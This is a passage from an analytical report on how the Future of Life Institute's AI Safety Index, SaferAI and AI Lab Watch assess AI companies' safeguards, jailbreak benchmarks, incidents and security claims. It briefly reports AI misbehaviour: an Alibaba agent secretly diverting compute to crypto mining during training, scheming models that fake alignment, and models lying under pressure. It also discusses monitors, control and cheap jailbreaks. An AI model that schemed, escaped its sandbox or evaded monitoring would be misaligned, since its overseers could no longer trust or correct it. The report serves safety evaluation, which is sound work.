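That adds up to about 19% of the score. The real share could be far higher or lower, and outsiders can't find out, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. They also can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

A company's own tests of its safeguards have no fixed place in this scheme. If the invented company published its filter's 97% result, a reviewer might see it in the Risk Assessment sheet, which draws on companies' reports about their models. But the indicators there mostly concern how dangerous a model's capabilities are and who checked them. OpenAI's entry on biology, for example, mentions safeguard testing only as a detail of method. Meta's entry does include a claim that its mitigations are sufficient. It says that the model Muse Spark reached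 the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without mitigations, and that Meta judged the residual risk with them to be "moderate or lower". Reviewers who found this claim convincing could reward it, but the index doesn't require them to examine it.

### What reviewers saw about risk treatment

The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain correspond to SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI supplied the indicators and its underlying evidence, and the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute's version leaves out much of SaferAI's detail. Its sheet on Risk Treatment has one row for mitigation measures and one for continuous monitoring, without separate marks for definition, proof and outside verification. Reviewers see a summary of each company's framework beside the relevant provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and of state laws in California, New York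 and Illinois.

The indicator measures how far a company has implemented its mitigation strategies, but the evidence listed for it consists mostly of plans. Google DeepMind's entry says that developers build safeguards, test them with automated evaluations and red teaming, write a safety case if the model has reached a critical capability level, and submit the result for review before release. OpenAI's entry describes a Safeguards Report, which must list the ways severe harm could occur, the measured efficacy of each safeguard, the residual risk and any notable limitations. The entry doesn't include the measurements, so reviewers can see only that OpenAI promises to measure efficacy.

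Meta's entry is the most specific about attackers. Meta's safeguards have to withstand competent and motivated adversaries, and the company distinguishes attackers who can only send requests to a model from those who can retrain it. xAI's entry lists safety training, system prompts and filters, but the institute's staff observe that xAI doesn't connect these measures to its own risk thresholds. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no framework, so their entries contain general pledges they signed.

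The staff summarised version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, although version 3.3 of the policy had taken effect eight days before the evidence deadline.

The grading scale for this domain doesn't require proof that mitigations work either. An A requires a comprehensive framework with clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, mitigations and governance, plus strong accountability and documentation. A C is for a basic framework that outlines mitigations but lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. An F means there is no credible framework. A company that set a clear 95% target for its filter but never tested the filter could get an A if the rest of its framework was good enough. The reviewers also didn't apply the scale strictly. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, but each received a D- rather than an F, partly because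 reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams.

Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions comes closest to what SaferAI calls assurance processes. It covers technical controls and protocols that detect and prevent misaligned behaviour while a company uses a model internally. Reviewers grade it together with the company's strategy for existential risks, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. For the safety research, the institute started with AI Lab Watch's list of publications and added newer work and companies that AI Lab Watch doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in this domain, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. These grades can't show how good a company's monitoring is, because a company that monitors its models well but has no strategy for superintelligence could still do badly.

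### Safeguards that users can remove

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and it can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. The institute distinguishes between letting customers fine-tune a model on the company's own platform, where the company can keep its filters running, and publishing the model's weights, which lets anyone retrain the model on their own hardware and disable its protections.

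DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the full weights of their frontier models, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of them. The other six companies keep the weights of their best models private, although Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud have released weaker models without such safeguards. Anthropic offers fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform to new users. Google offers fine-tuning for several Gemini models.

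For Anthropic and Google, the sheet records that the hosted services have safety mitigations but describes no test of them. The indicator is therefore useful for identifying companies whose safeguards a skilled user can remove, but gives little help in ranking the rest. Some of the sourcing is also careless. DeepSeek's entry is meant to document V4, but its link leads to the older R1, and Mistral's link leads to a Google search.

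### Incidents as evidence

The institute added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents and Response in Summer 2026, along with one on military use. It describes the incidents indicator as a reality check on the safety measures that companies disclose. Its evidence comes from news reports, lawsuits and the companies' own statements, so many of the claims are allegations, but some entries bear quite directly on whether a particular mitigation worked.

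In January 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over a 24-hour period. On 15 January the company announced technological measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Within days, investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X, so a rater would have been wrong to count the announced measures as evidence of safety.

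OpenAI's entry includes the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI staff had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened another account that it did not detect. Anthropic's entry concerns a hacking campaign that the company discovered in September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets and got into a few before the company banned their accounts.

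Some safeguards have also worked. During a training run at Alibaba, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The research team didn't notice, but the company's firewall triggered an alert.

The sheet also includes public evidence about containment. Security researchers found a DeepSeek database with over a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. Hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral. The institute admits that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they seldom disclose it, so failures like these are among the few pieces of evidence it has.

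Such a list is hard to turn into a fair comparison. A company with more users will have more incidents even if its safeguards are equally good. A company that investigates misuse and publishes what it finds will have a longer record than one that doesn't look. Anthropic's hacking case is public partly because Anthropic reported it, though critics complained that the report left out technical details other security teams would need. The record also ended on 3 June 2026, before AI models under test broke into outside companies' systems that summer.

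The entries aren't always reliable about which company did what. The sheet's entry for Alibaba Cloud describes emergency drills and tested methods for withdrawing a model, and cites the company survey, which Alibaba Cloud didn't return. The answers may be Z.ai's, since reviewers praised that company's arrangements for responding to incidents.

### Four sets of benchmarks

The benchmarks are the only part of the index based on measured behaviour across nearly all the companies. Other organisations run them, so the results don't depend on the companies' own claims.

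Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, which cover resistance to jailbreaks, social bias, simple harmful requests, hostile probing, and whether the model stays helpful while avoiding harm. The institute also uses Stanford's AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The best possible score on all three is 1.

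The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, averages scores from six tests, with lower scores being better. Two of the tests concern misuse. One measures how well AI agents resist malicious instructions, and the other measures whether models refuse hazardous questions about virology. The remaining four cover overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behavior in text-based games.

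| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
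| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Meta has no scores, because no results were available for Muse Spark. Its D- for Current Harms therefore rests entirely on other evidence.

Two of Google DeepMind's numbers are doubtful. Gemini scored zero on HELM's bias test, and its average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, the second lowest. The zero may be an artefact, since the test accepts only exact matches to the expected text. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's printed average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores it summarises, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

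The sheets also cover different models. For xAI, the benchmarks cover Grok 4.3, the fine-tuning sheet covers Grok 4.2 and the Risk Assessment sheet covers Grok 4.1, so an overall grade for the company mixes evidence about three models.

### What a benchmark shows about a determined attacker

Scores that average over bias, privacy and overconfidence don't reveal much about safeguards against misuse. Three of the component tests are more relevant. HarmBench, part of HELM Safety, measures resistance to jailbreaks, and higher scores are better. The other two tests come from the Center for AI Safety, and lower scores are better on both.

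| Company | HarmBench | Attacks on agents | Hazardous virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.94 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.99 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| xAI | 0.91 | 90.1 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.80 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.99 | no result | 99.5 |
| Mistral | 0.47 | 90.9 | 100.0 |

The virology column must show how often a model failed to refuse hazardous questions, because the institute's average treats low numbers as good on every test. If so, GPT-5.5 answered 84% of the questions that experts thought it should refuse, and Gemini answered nearly all of them. The institute's sheet instead describes the column as the rate at which models refuse, which would reverse the results and give DeepSeek and Mistral perfect scores.

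The three tests also give conflicting results, so a reviewer who saw only one could have ranked the companies very differently. Grok scored 0.91 on HarmBench, which looks robust, but was close to the bottom under attacks on agents. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen was joint first on HarmBench but answered almost every virology question.

A low HarmBench score shows that a model is easy to jailbreak. Mistral's model gave in to about half of a set of published jailbreaks, so an attacker wouldn't need any skill. A high score is weaker evidence that mitigations work, because the test prompts are fixed and known, and developers can train their models against similar ones. The score is also an average, while an attacker needs only one method that works reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 on HarmBench, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers could jailbreak it for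 under $300.

Z.ai's case illustrates two further limits. Its model had the best score on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, but the worst score, 0.46, on the HELM test of whether a model stays helpful while avoiding harm. Some of its AIR-Bench refusals may therefore reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its frontier model, so an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

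Benchmarks can also understate how well a company's safeguards work. They mostly test how a model answers a prompt, but companies also monitor accounts, ban users and restrict access to risky features. A model that answers many virology questions in a test might be harder to misuse in practice if the company reserves such answers for vetted scientists. The institute's sheet doesn't list which of these safeguards were active during the tests.

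The institute accepts much of this. It describes benchmark results as a floor rather than a complete picture, and reviewers said that passing such tests amounts to "basic functionality". The grading scale for Current Harms includes effectiveness, unlike the one for Safety Frameworks. An A requires strong resilience to adversarial attacks, and a C means reasonable robustness with serious harms mostly controlled. But the same grade also covers watermarking, privacy and military contracts. Anthropic's B- might mean that reviewers found its safeguards very strong but disliked its military work, or that they found both middling.

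### Grades in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026

The winter grades below are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Current Harms, Winter 2025 | Current Harms, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | C |
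| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D+ | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | not covered | F | not covered | F |

Anthropic's grade for its framework went up in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that its retreat from a promise to pause unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and threat modelling, and with new arrangements for outside reviews. Averaging the reviewers' grades hides this disagreement. The increase may also be tiny, because a domain score of 2.69 would be a C+ and 2.70 a B-.

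A framework without a promise to pause can still deserve a better grade if the rest of it has improved enough. But the promise matters a great deal for mitigations, because without it a control threshold is only a target. The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Russell says that companies used to promise to release a system only with safety measures suited to its capabilities, and now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

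The Current Harms grades are harder to compare between editions because the institute expanded the domain from seven indicators to nine, adding incidents and military use, and because most companies had newer models by the summer. Meta's fall from D+ to D- may reflect the new incident indicator. One reviewer cited the company's record on children's safety, including a New Mexico jury's finding that led to $375 million in penalties.

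The Future of Life Institute calls the index biannual. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the last winter edition on 2 December 2025. On 2 December 2026, the institute still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, with no sign of a new winter edition.

### Missing links between tests and risks

Several of the reviewers' comments concern the gap between what companies test and the risks they say they control. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to examine. A safeguard can be sufficient only for the risks a company has chosen to examine, so any risk left out at this stage is also missed in the later ones.

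The institute's staff also found no clear mapping in OpenAI's framework from its capability thresholds to particular tests or scores. Across the industry, thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards. xAI has some numerical thresholds, but no procedure connects exceeding them to a decision about release. Its framework even states that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. The panel called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding.

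Reviewers also criticised the lack of human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. According to the institute, no company ran one on the flagship model that the index covers. The Risk Assessment sheet does list preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial for Google DeepMind, but that entry draws partly on a report about an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The invented company's 95% target depends on its estimate of the risk without safeguards, and an uplift trial would provide evidence for that estimate.

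Almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. In the Summer 2026 survey, the institute asked companies for the first time to describe their financial and governance ties to each tester. The answers should help reviewers judge the testers' independence, but the institute has to take them on trust, as it does the companies' official reports. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. A company that understated its filter's failure rate could therefore earn a better grade, unless an incident or an outside benchmark exposed the error.

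### Detection without prevention

One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as the main way to keep AI safe. The reviewer's first reason was that "detection is not prevention", since finding deception inside a model doesn't stop the model from acting on it. The reviewer added that interpretability would catch most problems but not all, and that it draws attention to the model's internals and away from the context in which people use it. Panel members had similar doubts about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The institute advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

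The objection is correct that detecting danger doesn't prove that a company can control it. Even if a company showed that its monitor detects 99% of dangerous behaviour, the residual risk would depend on what happens after the alarm. To measure control, the company would have to count the harmful actions it stopped in time. Tumbler Ridge is a painful example, because OpenAI's staff had reportedly noticed the danger months before the shooting, and the ban that followed didn't keep the attacker off the service.

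Detection can still prevent harm if someone responds fast enough, and some misuse only becomes visible after it has begun. Anthropic's investigation of the hacking campaign came too late for the first victims, but it ended the group's access through the accounts it found. Preventive filters stop only what their designers anticipated. To evaluate either kind of safeguard, raters would need figures for how often it fails and how long the company takes to react. The institute asks companies about their emergency plans. OpenAI replied that it can withdraw a model worldwide and had done so with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, but it didn't say how long a withdrawal takes. The answers printed under Alibaba Cloud give a time of twelve hours for returning to an earlier version of a model, but it isn't clear which company gave those answers.

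## How AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims judge company arguments

On his website AI Safety Claims, Zach Stein-Perlman broke down companies' arguments that their models were safe and checked each step. SaferAI's scorers and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't have to do this. On his other website, AI Lab Watch, he gave companies percentage scores for a list of actions he thought they should take. Companies have replaced many of the models and policies he examined since he last updated the sites in September 2025, but the Future of Life Institute still drew on his work for its Summer 2026 index.

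### The scorecards of 2024 and 2025

Stein-Perlman launched his first scorecard in 2024, working alone and without funding. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had collected actions that would improve safety and evaluated some leading companies on them. He redid the content from scratch and replaced the scorecard in May 2025, announcing the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025).

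The 2025 scorecard rates seven companies in seven categories, each containing several criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted both the categories and the criteria by how important he thought something currently was for safety and how informative the criteria were about it. The table shows the scores on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025, in per cent.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
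|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
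| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The overall score is the weighted average of the category scores. For Google DeepMind, that gives

0.27 × 29 + 0.21 × 8 + 0.14 × 56 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.08 × 13 + 0.06 × 26 = 21.0

The mitigation categories, which cover scheming, misuse and extreme security, have 45% of the weight but added only 2.8 points to Google DeepMind's overall score, 2.4 to Anthropic's, 1.0 to OpenAI's and 0.4 to each of the others. Anthropic got about 21 of its 27 points from risk assessment and safety research. Anthropic leads overall, but Google DeepMind is slightly ahead on the mitigation categories alone, with about 6% of the available marks to Anthropic's 5%. The overall scores therefore don't rank the top two by their safeguards, although a gap that small doesn't mean much.

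Extreme security and misuse have equal weight, which is surprising because Stein-Perlman considers theft of model weights a much larger problem than misuse through a company's own service. This may be because companies disclose so little about security that the criteria can't reveal much.

### Marks for preparing

Companies earn marks for misuse prevention by preparing to stop catastrophic misuse of models on their own servers once those models can enable it. OpenAI scored 5%, Google DeepMind 4% and xAI 0%. These scores predate the safeguards that the three companies later defended publicly. A few days after 13 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first system it said was safe because of safeguards, and the other two companies followed in August.

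In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman wrote that of the three, only OpenAI had published decent evidence for its new safeguards. Google DeepMind used classifiers, which are separate models that detect harmful content, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost no information about them. The report didn't specify that the classifiers blocked dangerous outputs, so readers couldn't judge how well they did it.

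The security category expects a company to be ready, by the time AI massively speeds up research, to protect its weights and code even from top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. This standard corresponds to SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, so a company can have some security and still score 0%. OpenAI scored 0%, though Stein-Perlman guessed that its actual security was slightly above SL2.

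Stein-Perlman wanted such strong security because, if someone can immediately steal an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer can't slow down for safety without risking that a rival will overtake it. None of the companies seemed on track to him. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for an AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that its next security standard would protect against state-level attackers, but he thought that, without more of a plan, this amounted to "trust us". OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI hadn't mentioned future security. His August assessments fit the July scores of 5%, 3%, 0% and 0% fairly well.

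A scheming AI pretends to share its developer's goals while subverting safety measures to gain power. Companies earn marks for preparing to prevent scheming. If they can't prevent it reliably, they should prepare to catch some scheming models and to use potentially scheming models safely. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 8%. Its plan includes control, a set of techniques meant to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to. Stein-Perlman thought the plan was good in the abstract but not credible without more detail, especially from a company that had shared so little about its other safeguards.

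Anthropic, which scored 3%, promised that once its AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. OpenAI, which scored 2%, listed several ways to show that a system is safe from these risks. Some were reasonable and others confused, and Stein-Perlman expected the company to rely on the confused ones. The trigger for OpenAI's safeguards was also ambiguous. It seemed to be the model's autonomy, but AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that OpenAI didn't appear to measure this.

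### From a safety claim to its premises

AI Safety Claims examines arguments companies have made about particular models. When Stein-Perlman announced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, it covered only tests for dangerous capabilities. He planned to extend it to safeguards and safety cases because a company had said its model's safety depended on safeguards.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman argued that companies published capability test results that often showed strong performance, then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties, but OpenAI maintained that o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities and never explained why such a model wouldn't help a novice.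 Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

An argument that relies on safeguards has more steps. OpenAI's case that ChatGPT Agent wouldn't help someone build a biological weapon needs roughly these premises:

1. The model refuses most dangerous questions, and a separate monitor catches most of the answers that get through.
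2. Users can't find a jailbreak that keeps working.
3. When someone does find one, OpenAI notices and fixes it quickly.
4. Banning offenders keeps them out.
5. Nobody who would misuse the model can get hold of its weights.

OpenAI supported the first premise with test results. Its safety training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another, and the monitor scored 84% on a different set. As an illustration, if the model and the monitor failed independently, a dangerous request would get past both between about 0.5% (3% × 16%) and 2% (12% × 16%) of the time. The actual rate may differ, because OpenAI measured the two on different inputs and a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too. AI Lab Watch called the combination moderately robust and warned that sophisticated users might get past it more often than the test sets suggested.

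Stein-Perlman considered the second premise the shakiest. The averages are weak evidence for it, because one reliable jailbreak is enough to get around the safeguards. There was some outside evidence on the third. Testers including FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed them, but nobody published how hard it was to find new ones afterwards. Stein-Perlman rejected the fourth premise because he expected banned users to open other accounts.

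In August, OpenAI applied the same safeguards to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable as a precaution. That is sensible, but it makes the safeguards harder to judge from experience, because if no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

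### Security claims by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The fifth premise is about security. Stein-Perlman thought current models needed SL3, the level above the one Google DeepMind claimed. Only SL5 would give real assurance, but he thought even a safety-focused company shouldn't implement it alone, partly because less careful competitors would get ahead.

OpenAI's security claim was hard to identify. The company wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without saying which attackers it could keep out. Its system card for ChatGPT Agent had one paragraph on security, which AI Lab Watch called vacuous. Elsewhere the card mentioned "associated safeguards", which might or might not include security. OpenAI's own framework said they should, so Stein-Perlman inferred that the company probably believed it was meeting its standard. That standard was so vague that outsiders could not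 have disproved even an explicit claim to meet it.

Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 was clear but came with no justification. Stein-Perlman found it credible anyway without explaining why, but he seems to have judged it as he judged xAI, by asking how demanding the claim was and whether anything about the company made it likely to be true. SL2 is a modest level for a company with Google's resources, so an outsider can reasonably believe the claim without seeing an audit.

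Even if we accept the claim, the argument still fails, because Stein-Perlman thought SL2 was too low for the models the company already had. The company later raised its recommendation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new standard, "Security Level 2+", which keeps SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those attackers include criminal groups, so the new standard, at least as written, addresses the gap he had identified.

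xAI claimed the most of the three. In August 2025 it wrote that its security was good enough to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That would have been adequate for current models if true, but Stein-Perlman didn't believe it. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, he pointed out that few technology companies are that secure and that even Google doesn't claim to be. xAI had also given no sign that its security was better than its competitors'.

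He also mentioned two embarrassing events. On the day xAI made its claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that an engineer had stolen the company's entire code repository. The leaked chats are weak evidence, because a company might handle user data carelessly and still guard its model weights well. The theft is stronger evidence, if Musk's account is right. An outside group can bribe, threaten or hack an employee, so a company that can't stop its own engineer from taking its code probably can't stop a determined outside group either.

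xAI could have supported its claim without revealing anything useful to attackers. Stein-Perlman suggested letting an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, publishing the results of a penetration test (in which hired experts try to break in) with sensitive details removed, or at least outlining why the company believed the claim. He had asked for much the same from every developer in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*.

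All three companies also left out the possibility that a more sophisticated attacker could steal the weights even if extremists can't, and that the weights might then spread because the thief sold them, published them or stored them carelessly. In the August 2025 post, Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies avoid discussing this. If the danger is real, security against extremists can't be sufficient, however good the evidence that this security works.

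These verdicts depend a good deal on one person's sense of what is plausible. Someone who knew more about xAI's security team might have judged its claim differently, and Stein-Perlman said his figure for OpenAI was a guess. But he assessed separately what a company claimed, whether the claim was true, and whether it would be enough, so readers who disagree with one answer can still use the others.

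### xAI's numerical targets

xAI set numerical targets for misuse and honesty, which most companies avoid. It planned to ensure that any model with dangerous capabilities answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which happens to match the invented company's target for its filter. This looks like the kind of measurable target that Stelling and colleagues found in no framework, but it isn't clear what it measures, because xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied when users tried to jailbreak the model.

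xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, well below the target. A week after xAI published these figures, however, the model still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve gas. It soon stopped doing so, and Stein-Perlman's quick tests suggested that xAI had begun to filter certain words. He couldn't reconcile the low answer rate with what he had seen, but his best guess was that xAI had tested the model on unrealistic queries, such as ones in which the user openly states an intent to do harm.

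His main objection was that xAI measured the answer rate on a fixed set of questions and didn't mention any red teaming of its safeguards. He argued that a company has to publish red-teaming results to show that its safeguards are robust, or at least make specific claims about what they block, which outsiders could try to refute. He also found no plan for noticing and responding to new jailbreaks.

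xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, has a more developed account of how its safeguards should work. The company identifies critical steps in the major risk scenarios, with help from governments, testing firms and researchers, and adds overlapping safeguards to stop users from progressing through them. This gives a reason to expect the safeguards to reduce risk. Stein-Perlman's demand for test results would apply to it just as much.

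For loss of control, xAI would accept a model that lied less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. In this test, the model answers a question under pressure to lie, then answers the same question asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model's answer counts as a lie if it differs from the one it gives without the role.

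Stein-Perlman called the target "very silly". MASK measures whether a model will put helpfulness above honesty when asked to, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model that schemed would also have reason to behave well on a test, so a good result can't distinguish an aligned model from one that is faking. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. A model could pass without ever giving an honest answer if it lied in 49% of cases and evaded in the other 51%. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied 63% of the time, was honest 14% of the time, and evaded the question or gave some other answer in the rest.

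Stein-Perlman also noticed that xAI changed its report on Grok 4. The first version said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and found its hacking abilities to be below those of a human professional. Within about two days, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but still attributed the finding to third-party testing. Stein-Perlman found this somewhat suspicious and said he didn't know what had happened. Readers have much less reason to trust a claim of outside verification when they can't tell who did the verifying.

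### Objections to the percentages

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many numbers, in that case. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would convey less. Oliver Habryka, who did some of the design, added that readers can use the numbers to find where companies differ most without reading a huge amount of prose.

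Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give scores "based on guesswork" and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered him. The scorecard's design implies that 100% would mean full marks for every action on Stein-Perlman's list. It wouldn't mean that a company was safe, because, as AI Lab Watch acknowledges, the list isn't exhaustive and some important things are hard to measure. A score of 50% wouldn't mean that a company had removed half the risk, either. A reader of the 2024 scorecard had already warned that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable.

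Stein-Perlman largely concedes the point about guesswork. The site describes the weights and the scores on individual criteria as mostly judgement calls, and he endorses "the words more than the numbers". The top three companies would stay in the same order if all seven categories counted equally, with Anthropic at about 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. The judgements behind each category score matter more than the weights, and readers can check those judgements only by reading his reasons. For instance, OpenAI's 0% for extreme security could easily mislead someone who didn't know that the standard was protection against the world's best hackers.

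A reader at the Center for AI Safety criticized the 2024 scorecard at greater length. He thought it focused too heavily on AI systems escaping human control and that this focus should be stated openly. He complained that companies got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors) as for red teaming, even though outsiders can actually assess red teaming. He also thought the security scores were backward, since large technology companies have far more practice protecting valuable assets than start-ups do. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback and said he had some factual disagreements.

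The emphasis on loss of control remained in 2025, when scheming had almost twice the weight of misuse. Stein-Perlman defends this by arguing that people largely know how to prevent misuse through a company's own service, that everyone will notice the problem before it becomes catastrophic, and that companies can, in the worst case, stop offering their models widely. A reader who worries more about biological weapons than about scheming has good reason to reweight the scorecard.

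### Open weights, and promises as evidence

The same critic objected that the 2024 scorecard seemed to penalise companies for publishing their models' weights, which he didn't think was clearly bad at the time. On its face, the deployment criterion allowed such releases if a company kept its most powerful models private or named a risk assessment result that would make it stop publishing weights. But the remaining criteria gave points for specific safeguards that only work if the company keeps control of the model, so a company that published weights after a careful assessment would still have lost those points.

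Another reader, who had advised on the project, at first thought the critic was wrong, then looked again and called the problem a bug. He argued that releasing the weights of a model like Meta's Llama 3 was probably good if it was part of a sound overall policy. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed and that his site contradicted itself by saying elsewhere that the criteria required private weights. He hadn't put much effort into the problem because he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score.

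The 2025 wording mostly avoids this problem, because companies earn marks for being ready by the time their models become dangerous. A company could publish a weak model's weights now and do well on misuse if it had a credible plan to keep stronger ones private. Meta and DeepSeek both publish weights and both scored 0% for misuse prevention, but xAI and Microsoft also scored 0%, so openness alone doesn't explain the scores. A company that planned to publish the weights of dangerous models would do badly, and Stein-Perlman would presumably defend this, because anyone who has the weights can switch the safeguards off.

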